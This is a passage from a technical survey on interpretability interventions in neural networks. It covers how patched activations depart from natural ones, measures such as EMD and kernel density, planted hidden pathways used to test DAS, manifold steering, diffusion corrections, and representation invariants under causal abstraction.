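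This doesn't tell us how common hidden pathways are in unmodified models. In those models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful patches of the usual kinds lost more than a typical natural lead when they enforced the ranges. The main exception came from Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred DAS from the direction it had originally learned and from the activations' main direction of variation. Of the 154 patches that succeeded on subject–verb agreement under this restriction, 49 depended on neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen call these only candidates for hidden pathways, since later layers can react to the enforced limits and exaggerate the loss.

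The low figure for ordinary patches is reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the modified models, the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of the successes that depended on such pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of the successes that depended on unnatural combinations of individually natural values.

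## Measuring and reducing departures from natural activations

Researchers can't list every natural activation at a site, so they compare patched activations with a sample of natural ones. Grant and colleagues use one measure that compares whole batches of activations and others that assess one patched activation at a time.

### Four measures

The earth mover's distance (EMD) compares two batches of equal size. We pair each vector in one batch with a different vector in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average distance between partners as small as possible. That average is the EMD. (Grant and colleagues compute a faster approximation of it, the Sinkhorn loss.)

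Even two batches of natural activations differ somewhat, so the EMD needs a baseline. For each intervention, Grant and colleagues take a natural activation that the patched one should reproduce. The baseline is the EMD between these targets and the natural sample. Suppose half of the natural activations are at 0 and half at 10, and every intervention correctly produces 10. The EMD between the patched and natural activations is 5, because half of the patched activations have to pair with a natural one 10 units away. The baseline is also 5, so the EMD doesn't indicate a departure.

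The other three measures assess a single patched vector v:

- For the distance to a local plane, we take a group of neighbouring natural activations, find the flat plane that accounts for at least 95 percent of their variance (by principal component analysis, or PCA), and measure how far v is from it.
- For the local linear reconstruction error, we combine the natural activations nearest to v, with weights that add up to 1, to get as close to v as possible. The error is the distance that remains.
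- For the kernel density, we put a Gaussian bump of width h on each of the n natural activations and average their heights at v.

Up to a constant, the density in D dimensions is

p(v) = (1 / (n hᴰ)) Σ exp(−‖v − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

where the xᵢ are the natural activations. Grant and colleagues report −log p(v), so that larger values mean a greater departure. In the three-unit network, the natural activations form a line, and the plane distance and the reconstruction error of (3, 2, 1) both equal its distance from that line, 2.45.

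### What the measures miss

A low EMD doesn't mean the interventions worked. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of class-A and class-B activations, and the interventions are meant to turn each class into the other. If the interventions do nothing, the patched batch is identical to the natural one and the EMD is 0. The EMD is also an average, so a few very unnatural vectors among a thousand hardly change it.

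The plane distance does not measure how far along the plane a vector lies. If the inputs to the three-unit network only ranged from −10 to 10, the activation (100, 0, 100) would be far from any natural one, but its plane distance and reconstruction error would both be 0. Grant and colleagues describe the reconstruction as a convex combination, but their formula allows negative weights, so the reconstruction can extrapolate beyond the sample. The kernel density would detect that (100, 0, 100) is far from the natural activations.

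All three single-vector measures run into trouble in thousands of dimensions. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Natural activations then have a length of about 64, and any two of them are about 90 apart. Their mean, the zero vector, is only about 64 from each of them. With a sample of 1,000 activations and 30 neighbours, the comparison comes out as follows (these are new calculations):

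| Vector | Distance to nearest natural activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| A new natural activation | about 88 | about 63 |
| The mean | about 62 | about 11 |

The mean looks more natural than a natural activation, although its length is 0. Its kernel density is also higher for every width h. The plane distance gives a similar result because 30 points span at most 29 directions, and nearly all of a new activation lies outside them. The distortion should be smaller for real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer directions, but vectors near the middle of the sample still score as more natural on these measures.

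A fixed threshold can fail just as badly if it ignores the number of dimensions. *reward-lens* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean after rescaling each direction by its natural spread. By default, it flags any distance above 2. For normally distributed activations, this would flag about 5 percent of natural values in one dimension, 95 percent in ten dimensions, and practically all of them in 768 dimensions, where the typical distance is about 28. If the library applies its formula as written, the flag is therefore weak evidence about whether an activation is natural. Researchers could set a better threshold using the distances of natural activations not used to estimate the mean and spread.

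Liu and Chen tested some of these measures in a small synthetic network. They set each measure's threshold to catch 90 percent of the interventions that used a planted pathway. At those thresholds, the plane distance also flagged 93 percent of harmless edits in directions that later computations did not use, and the distance to the nearest natural activation flagged 95 percent. The algorithm from Grant and colleagues, which tests whether the departure changes any output, flagged only 4 percent of them.

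In the language models, both distances did worse than guessing at identifying which successes on the pronoun task had needed a planted pathway, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the answer, while genuine successes often required larger edits.

### Measured departures

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations away from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, which they used to change which entity a model associates with which attribute. Sparse autoencoder intervention replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Boundless DAS is the variant of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

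| Method | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts at 4 token positions per layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 activations |
| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, at the layer in the original experiment | 1,000 activations |

In all three cases, the EMD was larger than the natural baseline. We can't use these results to rank the methods, since the layers, tasks and sample sizes differ.

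In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare sparse autoencoder reconstructions with natural activations using another measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two batches as if both were Gaussian. With 50,000 activations from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and natural activations was 1.99, while the distance between two natural batches was 0.22. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60, so the sampling error is large even with 50,000 activations. The Fréchet distance would be zero between a circle and a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance, so a low value doesn't establish that two batches have the same shape.

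*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler check. It steers, patches and adds noise to activations in Gemma 3, then compares each altered activation with the original. Cosine similarities were above 0.99, and length ratios were between 0.91 and 1.10. The paper concludes that the altered activations stay within the natural range, because natural activations at the same position differ from one another by similar amounts. But a subspace patch never moves the base further than a whole-state patch, so it would usually pass this test even if it produced an impossible combination.

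A more useful control in the same experiment is the next token position, where edits moved the activations by similar amounts but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. The size of the departure alone therefore can't explain the effect, though an edit at the first position might still activate a hidden pathway.

### The counterfactual latent loss

If we can measure a departure, we can also train an alignment map to reduce it. Grant and colleagues do this with a loss from *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025). Grant originally developed the loss to compare two networks when researchers can record the activity of one but can't intervene on it, as is often the case with a brain. Researchers can't observe how such a network would behave after a patch, but they can search the recordings for an activation that already has the desired variable values. Training moves the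 patched vector towards this recorded activation, which is called the counterfactual latent vector.

Grant tested the loss on pairs of small recurrent networks that count objects, treating one network in each pair as inaccessible during training. When that network later received patches, the maps trained with the loss had higher interchange accuracy than those from two forms of model stitching, an older method for learning to translate one network's activations into another's.

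Grant and colleagues use the same idea within a single network. If a patched activation should represent the values u and w for two variables, they collect natural activations with those values and average them to get the target t. For a patched vector h, the loss is

L_CL = ½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

where cos(h, t) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They multiply this by a weight ε and add it to the usual DAS loss. Training then favours maps that produce both the right output and an activation close to the target.

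They applied it to Boundless DAS in the 7-billion-parameter model. The task uses continuous quantities, so few activations in the existing dataset had exactly the right values, and they generated a new input for each intervention to supply a target. For small ε, the EMD fell while interchange accuracy stayed the same.

The three-unit network suggests why this can help. For a base of 1 and a source of 5, the target is (5, 0, 5). The patch along h₃ ends 4 units from the target, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 ends 4.90 units away, and the patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2 reaches it exactly. The ordinary DAS loss is the same for all three directions, since they all give the right output, but the added loss is lowest for the one that always produces natural activations.

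However, an average of natural activations need not itself be natural, as we saw with the two class-A states in the ReLU circuit. If we use their average as the target, we get the following losses:

| State | Distance from target | L_CL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.71 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0.71 | −0.18 | 0.5 |
| B1 + δ | 0.50 | −0.34 | 0.5 |
| B2 + δ | 0.50 | −0.34 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A1 and A2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

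Both natural states have a higher loss than B1 + δ, which relies on a hidden pathway. B1 + δ and B2 + δ also have the same loss. These losses and the distances for the three-unit network are new calculations. Using one suitable natural activation as the target, as Grant originally did, avoids the averaging problem, but training then also moves the patched vector towards details of that input that are unrelated to the variables.

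### Applying the loss to each variable separately

Grant and colleagues also tried a modified loss that compares only the components within each variable's subspace, and used it without the DAS loss. They tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. The first feature was near −1 or 1 and the second near 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving ten classes. They trained a small network to recognise the classes, then learned alignment maps for the two features.

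Maps trained with the DAS loss produced much larger departures from natural activations along the feature dimensions, with an EMD of 0.032 compared with 0.007 for the modified loss. Interchange accuracy on classes that had not appeared in training was still close to perfect in both cases, at 99.7 percent for the DAS loss and 99.9 percent for the modified loss.

In a harder test, they divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, trained a map on one, and tested it on the other. Maps trained with the modified loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, a linear regression on the EMD during training explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the other group. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EMD.

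This is weaker evidence that smaller departures cause better transfer. The 30 runs combined three training objectives, which could have affected the EMD and the accuracy separately. The errors around the regression line were also strongly skewed, so a few poor runs may have strongly influenced the fit.

The modified loss also lacks the advantage that the original has in the three-unit network. A patch along any direction, including (1, 1, 0)/√2, copies the source's component along that direction exactly, so it matches the target within that subspace. Because the modified loss leaves out the rest of the activation, it does not measure whether the copied value is compatible with what remains of the base.

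Grant and colleagues warn that neither version rules out hidden pathways. Making departures smaller reduces the risk, but even a small departure may activate a hidden pathway. They also acknowledge that the loss does not distinguish between harmless and pernicious departures.

### Projection, unit audits and penalties on later layers

A researcher can also correct a patched activation after the intervention. In local projection, we take the nearest natural activations of the intended class, compute their mean μ and their r main directions of variation, and put those directions in the columns of a matrix Q. The corrected activation is

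μ + QQᵀ(v − μ)

This keeps only the part of v that lies in the local plane. The algorithm that Grant and colleagues use to classify departures starts with the same calculation and then tests the discarded part. Neither procedure is reliable if the local plane approximates the natural set poorly. The projection can also remove a real effect, as it did for B2 + δ.

Grant and colleagues also suggest checking whether each ReLU unit that is active after the patch is ever active on natural inputs of the intended class. In the ReLU circuit, this check would flag B1 + δ but not B2 + δ. In language models whose nonlinear functions rarely output exactly zero, the check needs a tolerance for near-zero values.

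Liu and Chen tested a similar audit, a version of their range test that restricts only rarely active neurons. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying the successes that depended on planted pathways when those pathways used new silent units, but only 0.51 to 0.77 when they used neurons already active on natural inputs.

They also tried to stop DAS from finding such pathways during training by adding a penalty to its loss for later MLP activations far from a plane fitted to natural runs with the desired answer. The table shows the results in GPT-2 for the pronoun task. A success counts as pathway-dominated if a planted pathway supplied more than half of the winning answer's lead.

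| Planted pathway | Success without penalty | Pathway-dominated | Success with penalty | Pathway-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 98% | 98.5% | 87% | 4.5% |
| One existing neuron | 94% | 100% | 88% | 4.7% |
| 64 existing neurons | 96% | 100% | 89% | 4.5% |

Most of the successes with the penalty therefore used the model's own computation, and the success rate fell only slightly. But the penalty helped much less when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using its original direction and the activations' main directions of variation. DAS still succeeded in 17 to 41 percent of cases, and pathways dominated at least 92 percent of those successes. The penalty works well when training can find a natural mechanism, but researchers usually don't know beforehand whether it can. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

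### Steering along curves

Other researchers try to stay near natural activations by moving along a curve instead of a straight line. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 22 percent of the way from the centre to the circle, far from any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "Which day is four days after Monday?", reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 dimensions, averaged them by correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages. They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points along each path.

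On the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and added up each path's distance from it:

| Answers | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
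| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved paths gave outputs closer to natural ones, by a factor of 2.8 on average. This doesn't establish that the activations were natural, since an unnatural activation can produce a natural output. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also searched for activations that would produce a sequence of natural outputs. The activations they found followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did. For days, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. But they searched only 32 of the main directions of variation in natural activations, so they couldn't have found a hidden pathway that required any other direction.

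*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curves when steering a model's estimate of an average between 300 and 700. Straight steering moved the model's predictions well outside the intended distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steers a model's persona along paths built from links between neighbouring activations, and notes that this is equivalent to straight steering where the surface is flat.

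Fitting a curve through averages requires labelled examples. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) needs no labels because it learns distances between activations from differences between their outputs. Its paths reached the intended answers on four arithmetic tasks and gave more natural outputs than other methods on the tasks with fewer possible answers. Because the method uses outputs to choose its paths, natural outputs are weaker evidence here that the activations are natural.

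*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) fits one curved surface to all the data, because local neighbourhoods are hard to define in high dimensions without an enormous sample. On highly curved artificial surfaces in 512 dimensions, the method stayed about three times closer to the surface than straight steering did. In language models, it moves an activation along the fitted surface and then adds back the part of the original activation that lay outside the surface. That part may be incompatible with the new position, just as the two parts of a subspace patch may be incompatible with each other.

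These methods are most useful for producing intermediate values. An interchange intervention copies a value that occurs in the source, so it needs no path between the source and the base.

### Generative models of activations

A generative model learns what natural activations look like without assuming that they form a plane or a curve. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. The activations came from the middle layers of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. During training, they mixed each activation z with random noise e to get (1 − t)z + te, and the diffusion model learned to predict e − z. The trained model can turn pure noise into a new activation by repeatedly subtracting a fraction of the predicted difference.

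For the smaller Llama model, activations generated in this way had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from natural ones, compared with 1.99 for the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The autoencoder's task was easier because it started from natural activations. For the larger model, the distances were closer, at 5.93 and 6.91 respectively.

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal share of noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit. When they steered with 500 sparse-autoencoder directions, the correction made the text more fluent for the same strength of steering, as graded by a language model. The correction also helped with steering towards personality traits and positive sentiment, and diffusion models trained with more computation gave better results for sentiment.

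Fluent text is a reasonable goal for steering, but it isn't enough for testing a mechanism. The correction could change the variable the researcher just patched, so they would have to check its value again afterwards. It could also change the output by itself. When Luo and colleagues passed unedited activations through the same process, the 8-billion-parameter model's error in predicting text increased by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder. An experiment would therefore need a control run that applies the same correction to the unpatched base.

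Luo and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model could also flag unusual activations by how badly it predicts the noise, but they haven't tested this. Such a score might fail to distinguish rare activations from impossible ones, as density measures do. Their diffusion models also process each token's activation separately, without the surrounding text as input. Suppose we replace the state at the equals sign in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47. The new state is natural by itself, so the score gives no basis for rejecting it, even though the states at the earlier positions still represent 17 and 25.

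## What a representation invariant for a neural network would have to provide

Distances, densities and diffusion models estimate how unusual an activation is, whereas a representation invariant specifies beforehand which activations are valid. The alignment map has to be correct on all of the valid ones. The theory behind interchange interventions allows for such an invariant but doesn't supply one.

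### The domain of the map in causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the high-level model as sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. A map τ takes states of the network L to states of the high-level model H, and a second map ω takes interventions on L to interventions on H. The two models agree exactly if, for every intervention i on which ω is defined,

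τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

This is the commuting condition of data refinement, with interventions in place of operations. Both maps may be partial. If an intervention leads to a state outside τ's domain, the left side takes a special value that matches no state of H, so the equation fails. Beckers and Halpern (2019) required the map for each variable to cover every possible value, and Geiger and colleagues dropped this requirement to gain flexibility.

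Researchers build τ from smaller maps. They assign each high-level variable a group of network variables and a map π, and ignore the remaining network variables. For interchange interventions, they run both models on each input, and π maps the group's value in the network to the variable's value in the high-level model. π is undefined for group values that no input produces. If two inputs give a group the same value but give its high-level variable different values, no such map exists and the abstraction fails.

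The theory restricts the map to reachable values, but only one group at a time. A combined state is in τ's domain whenever each group's value is in the domain of its own map, so the domain is a product. The ignored group can take any value. In the three-unit network, suppose the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries x and we ignore everything perpendicular to it. Patching from input 5 into input 1 gives (3, 2, 1), which has the same component along that direction as input 5 does. The map therefore gives 5, the output is 5, and the intervention counts as a success.

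The definitions of the three interventions don't require the resulting activation to be natural either. In an ordinary interchange intervention, each group takes the value it has on some source input, and different groups may use different sources. A recursive intervention copies values from a run that already contains an intervention, so even the copied value might not occur in an unmodified run. The distributed version, which DAS uses, swaps values in new coordinates.

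Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that interchange interventions are "constrained to the space of values achieved for actual inputs". This is true of each copied value but not of the combination. The same applies to the similar remark by Wu and colleagues about the three-unit network.

Exact agreement is a stricter standard than the usual score because the equation covers every group, not just the output. If the maps apply only to values that inputs produce, then after each interchange intervention every later group must also have such a value, much as every operation on a data structure must end in a valid state. The paper doesn't draw this consequence. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it can't detect a failure in the groups between the intervention and the output. It is also an average, whereas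 a single counterexample refutes a programmer's proof. Another version of approximate abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to Beckers and colleagues, is closer to the programmer's standard because it takes the largest error over all interventions.

### A map that gives values for invalid states

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why the domain matters, although they use it for another purpose. A small network receives two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1, and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. For the first pair, two hidden neurons compute

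a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Two more neurons, a₃ and a₄, do the same for the second pair. Later neurons combine the sums S = a₁ + a₂ and T = a₃ + a₄ into

y = |S − T| − 0.99S − 0.99T

A positive y means "not alike", and any other value means "alike". (The paper prints the last two weights without minus signs, but then the network would misjudge two unequal pairs.)

The high-level model has a variable for whether the first pair is equal, and the map sets it to "equal" when a₁ = a₂. Inputs can produce only three values of (a₁, a₂), but the formula also works for all others. The table covers the case where the second pair is equal, so T is 0. The calculations are new.

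| (a₁, a₂) | Natural? | Value from the map | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | equal | alike | alike |
| (1, 0) | yes | unequal | not alike | not alike |
| (0, 1) | yes | unequal | not alike | not alike |
| (1, 1) | no | equal | alike | not alike |
| (0.5, 0.5) | no | equal | alike | not alike |
| (7, 0) | no | unequal | not alike | not alike |

We get the state (1, 1) if we copy a₁ alone from a run on the pair (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1). As with ([4, 4], 2) in the array set, the formula gives this state a value, but the rest of the computation is inconsistent with that value. The high-level model therefore describes this network correctly only if we restrict the map.

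We could restrict it to the three natural values, or we could state an invariant that in each pair of neurons, at least one is 0 and the other is either 0 or between 1 and 100. S and T are then each 0 or between 1 and 100. If both are 0, y is 0. If only one is 0, y is 0.01 times the other, which is positive. If neither is 0, the larger is at most 100 times the smaller, so y is not positive, because that would require the larger to be more than 199 times the smaller. The network is therefore right on every state that satisfies the invariant, including infinitely many that no input produces, such as those with (7, 0) as the first pair.

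### Six conditions

Let J be a condition on the activations at one site, J′ a condition at the next site, and F the computation between them. To do the work of a representation invariant, J would have to meet the following requirements:

1. We can decide whether an activation h satisfies J by examining h, without looking for an input that produces it. This is what allows a programmer to write checkRep.
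2. Every natural activation satisfies J, just as a constructor must establish the invariant.
3. If h satisfies J, then F(h) satisfies J′. In software, every operation preserves one and the same invariant. An activation passes through each layer only once, so a network needs a chain of conditions instead.
4. On every activation that satisfies J, the alignment map gives a value, and applying F and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the corresponding step of the high-level model. This is the programmer's obligation to make the two routes agree.
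5. If the base and source activations satisfy J, so does the patched one. Programmers don't prove anything like this about outside code, because they prevent it from changing the stored state in the first place.
6. Researchers choose J without using the results of the search for the alignment map, much as a programmer states the invariant before starting the proof.

The invariant for the small network meets all of these requirements. We can check it from the four neurons, all 16 inputs satisfy it, and it comes from the weights rather than from a search. No other aligned site lies between these neurons and the answer, so the only requirement on later layers is that they produce the right answer. A swap preserves the invariant if it copies both neurons of a pair.

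### The activation manifold as a set of reachable states

The activation manifold corresponds to the set of states a program can reach. An activation is on the manifold if some input produces it, so deciding whether it is on the manifold is as hard as deciding whether a program can reach a given state. A representation invariant, by contrast, is a stated condition that we can check directly, and it usually also holds for some states the program can't reach.

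An activation can therefore be unnatural and still valid, like (7, 0). Rejecting every unnatural activation would be too strict, like rejecting an array because its unused cells contain numbers that no sequence of calls could leave there. A region that contains every natural activation may also contain invalid ones. For example, the square in which a₁ and a₂ both lie between 0 and 1 contains every natural value of the pair, but it also contains (1, 1), which is invalid.

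Fitted curves and density models are neither the reachable set nor an invariant. They may leave out rare natural activations, and a good fit does not prove that later layers respond correctly to every activation they include.

A network may also have several possible invariants, as with the two planes in the three-unit network. A programmer decides which states are valid, but nobody makes that decision when training a network. An invariant for a trained network is therefore a hypothesis about how its weights work, and researchers have to find evidence for it.

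### Conditions that researchers can infer or prove

Tools for finding conditions on hidden activations already exist, though they were built for other purposes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that records one layer's activations on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict a property of the output from them. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, for example that neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off. The tool then uses a solver, Marabou, to look for an input that satisfies the rule but whose output lacks the property. If Marabou shows that no such input exists, the rule is proved. The method goes back to *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019).

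In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the solver Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule concerns the ten neurons of the last layer, and the proof covers the range of inputs and activations spanned by the training images that satisfy it. Marabou did not finish proving a rule for the digit 2, which concerns the 32 neurons of the layer before. In 20 minutes, it excluded six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

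These rules differ from invariants in two ways. First, they are sufficient conditions for a particular answer, so natural inputs may violate them. The rule for 5 covers 81 percent of the relevant training images, and the rule for 2 covers only 16 percent. Joining many rules with "or" would come closer to a condition that every natural activation satisfies. Second, the proofs apply only to activations that some input produces, but a patch may create an activation that satisfies the rule even though no input produces it.

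Gopinath and colleagues also describe a way to use these rules that is closer to the chain of conditions a network needs. To prove that every input with property A leads to an output with property B, they look for a condition σ at a middle layer and prove separately that A implies σ and that σ implies B. If the proof that σ implies B considers only the later layers and holds for any activation that satisfies σ, it also covers patched activations that satisfy σ.

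Their one test on a large model is discouraging. They applied the tool to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using vectors of 263,168 numbers from one layer. It found a rule with six thresholds for images that CLIP classifies correctly. The rule made no mistakes on the training images, but CLIP was right about only 67 percent of the new images that satisfied it. The published percentages imply a test set with 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly classified images, so CLIP was right about 67 percent of all the test images as well. The rule therefore told them nothing about new images. (This is a new calculation.)

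Bound propagation starts from a region of inputs instead of a sample of activations. *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains that the method computes, layer by layer, a region certain to contain every activation those inputs produce. This gives a chain of conditions that inputs in the starting region satisfy by construction. The simplest version uses a separate interval for each neuron.

Intervals are too loose for the small network. If its inputs range from 0 to 1, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and a₁ and a₂ each lie between 0 and 1. These bounds are correct, but they allow (1, 1), which the network cannot produce. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses zonotopes, which are convex shapes that can relate coordinates to one another, and so can represent the fact that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ add up to zero. But any convex shape that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the map is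 wrong. To get the relation we need, we have to split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then a₂ is 0, and otherwise a₁ is 0. Verifiers split problems this way, and *Out of the Shadows* aims to reduce the number of splits they need.

A condition can also capture such relations by combining several boxes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training examples by which neurons are on, merges similar groups, and draws a box around the hidden activations of each resulting cluster. In the small network, three boxes around the three natural values of the first pair would exclude both (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The method checks new inputs quickly while a network is in use. But its boxes come from samples, so a natural activation may fall outside all of them, and nothing is proved about the activations inside.

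*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) studies neural networks that control physical systems, together with certificates, which are functions that guarantee safe behaviour if they satisfy certain conditions. To reduce the computation needed for proof, a monitor computes which states the system could soon reach and verifies the certificate only there, rather than everywhere beforehand. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. Researchers could try something similar with patches, verifying the later layers only in a small region around each patched activation.

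None of these works proves a condition on the activations of a language model. The evidence that an alignment map is correct throughout some region is even weaker. Except in small networks whose weights people can analyse by hand, it consists mainly of interchange accuracies on sampled pairs.

Choosing the condition independently of the search is easier. Tanyel and Ayvaz call objectives that ignore the effect of the intervention "representation-only", and researchers could fit J with such an objective before they train a map. But this alone wouldn't rule out the lookup tables in the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. If J leaves enough unused activations for every possible output, the construction could probably place its table inside J, so researchers would still need to limit the maps themselves.

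### Why swaps break useful invariants

Two of the requirements conflict. Suppose J still holds whenever we replace part p of one activation with the same part of another and keep the rest, q. By the argument for the product condition, J must then consist of one condition on p and a separate condition on q. It therefore can't restrict which values of p occur with which values of q, although the most useful invariants do.

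MIT's course reading gives a simple example, a program that stores a rational number as a numerator and a denominator. The invariant requires the denominator to be positive and the two numbers to have no common factor. If we copy the denominator of 1/6 into 3/4, we get 3/6. The denominator is still positive, because that condition concerns only the denominator. But 3/6 violates the invariant because 3 and 6 have a common factor, even though each number occurs in valid fractions.

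An invariant can be used to detect bad swaps only if some swaps break it. The base and the source both satisfy the invariant, so if every swap preserved it, every patched activation would satisfy it too.

The conflict disappears when the relations lie entirely within the parts we copy. In the small network, a₁ is related to a₂, but the first pair of neurons can take any of its values alongside any value of the second pair. The case is harder when a carry is stored next to the digits that determine it. To keep J closed under swaps, we would have to include every combination of digits and carry, and the later layers would have to handle all of them correctly. Training doesn't directly optimize the layers for the impossible combinations, because those never occur.

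### Keeping related parts consistent

Researchers can copy related parts together. In the small network this means copying both neurons of a pair, and for a variable that lies on a curve it means moving along the curve. Before steering along their fitted curves, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along each activation curve with distances along the corresponding curve of output probabilities. The correlations were 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages, against 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36 for straight-line distances between the activations. These results support the choice of curve without relying on the effect of any patch. But copying more parts together makes it harder to tell which of them mattered, and copying the entire state makes it impossible.

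An operation may break an invariant temporarily if it restores the invariant before finishing, so another option is to repair the activation after the swap. But the repair can undo the swap. Reducing 3/6 to 1/2 restores the invariant and preserves the number, but it replaces the denominator we had just copied. A repair in a network has to produce a valid activation and preserve the variable under test. The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues learns from unlabeled activations, so its training doesn't indicate which part of an edit to keep.

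We could also choose the source so that the result is valid. For the base 3/4, any source whose denominator is not a multiple of 3 works, such as 2/5, which gives 3/5. If researchers had a condition they could check, they could run all the swaps and report accuracy separately for those that satisfy it. The counterfactual latent loss of Grant and colleagues relies on a similar idea, since its targets are natural activations that already have the desired combination of values. No source works when the combination is impossible, as with a carry of 0 for the units digits 7 and 5. High accuracy on the remaining pairs would then give us no information about the impossible ones.

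*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead allows mixed states and proves a limit on how much they change the output. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the activations outside it and see whether the output stays about the same. The paper considers every replacement that the network can produce from a continuous region of inputs. It connects two copies of the network with separate inputs, where the first supplies the replacements and the second contains the circuit. A verifier then has to prove that no input to the first copy, within the region, changes the output by more than a chosen amount.

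This is in effect a proof about infinitely many interchange interventions. The replacements all come from one source input, so they are consistent with each other, but they may be inconsistent with the activations in the circuit. That doesn't matter here because the proof covers the mixed states directly. Hadad and colleagues applied the method to image models that are standard in verification research, and only for a chosen set of base inputs. Such a proof shows that the replaced activations are unimportant for those inputs, but it doesn't show what the remaining ones represent. It also may not identify a unique circuit. In one of their toy examples, the output is x₂. A component that carries x₂ directly is a sufficient circuit, but so is a pair of components that computes x₂ from x₁ and a combination of x₁ and x₂.

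If none of these options works, the researcher can make a narrower claim. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence about associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, and they warn that an observed effect may reflect the intervention procedure. For example, Shih and colleagues' oversized steering vectors produced 54 percent of the reference effect in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. These results support the claim that the vectors restore the task, but not that they recreate the model's normal state.

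### The case against requiring an invariant

A network can need an invariant even though it computes an output for every vector. A program may crash if it looks for a third cell in a two-cell array, but no activation makes a network fail in this way. However, the array code also runs without error on ([4, 4], 2), and its answers no longer match the set we take the state to represent. A network can have the same problem, as (1, 1) shows.

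A better reason to use invalid states is that they let us separate things that always occur together, which is what makes interventions valuable. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, so we can't tell by observation which of them the output depends on. If we set h₁ to 5 and leave h₃ at 1, the output stays at 1, and we learn that h₁ is disconnected. We could not have run this experiment if we had allowed only states that satisfy the invariant h₁ = h₃, because the state (5, 0, 1) violates it.

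This experiment measures how the output depends on the neurons, and the result is correct whether or not (5, 0, 1) represents any number. We need an invariant when we say what the patched state represents. The invariant must limit which results researchers treat as evidence about what an activation means, but it need not limit which interventions they run.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest another argument for unnatural combinations, though they don't direct it against invariants. They adopt an account on which a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part could misrepresent the property. Their example is a variable that should record whether two faces have the same expression. Setting it to "different" when both faces are smiling makes it misrepresent them. A network that never makes mistakes on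 natural inputs can misrepresent something only under an intervention, so requiring the whole run to look natural would exclude this test for misrepresentation.

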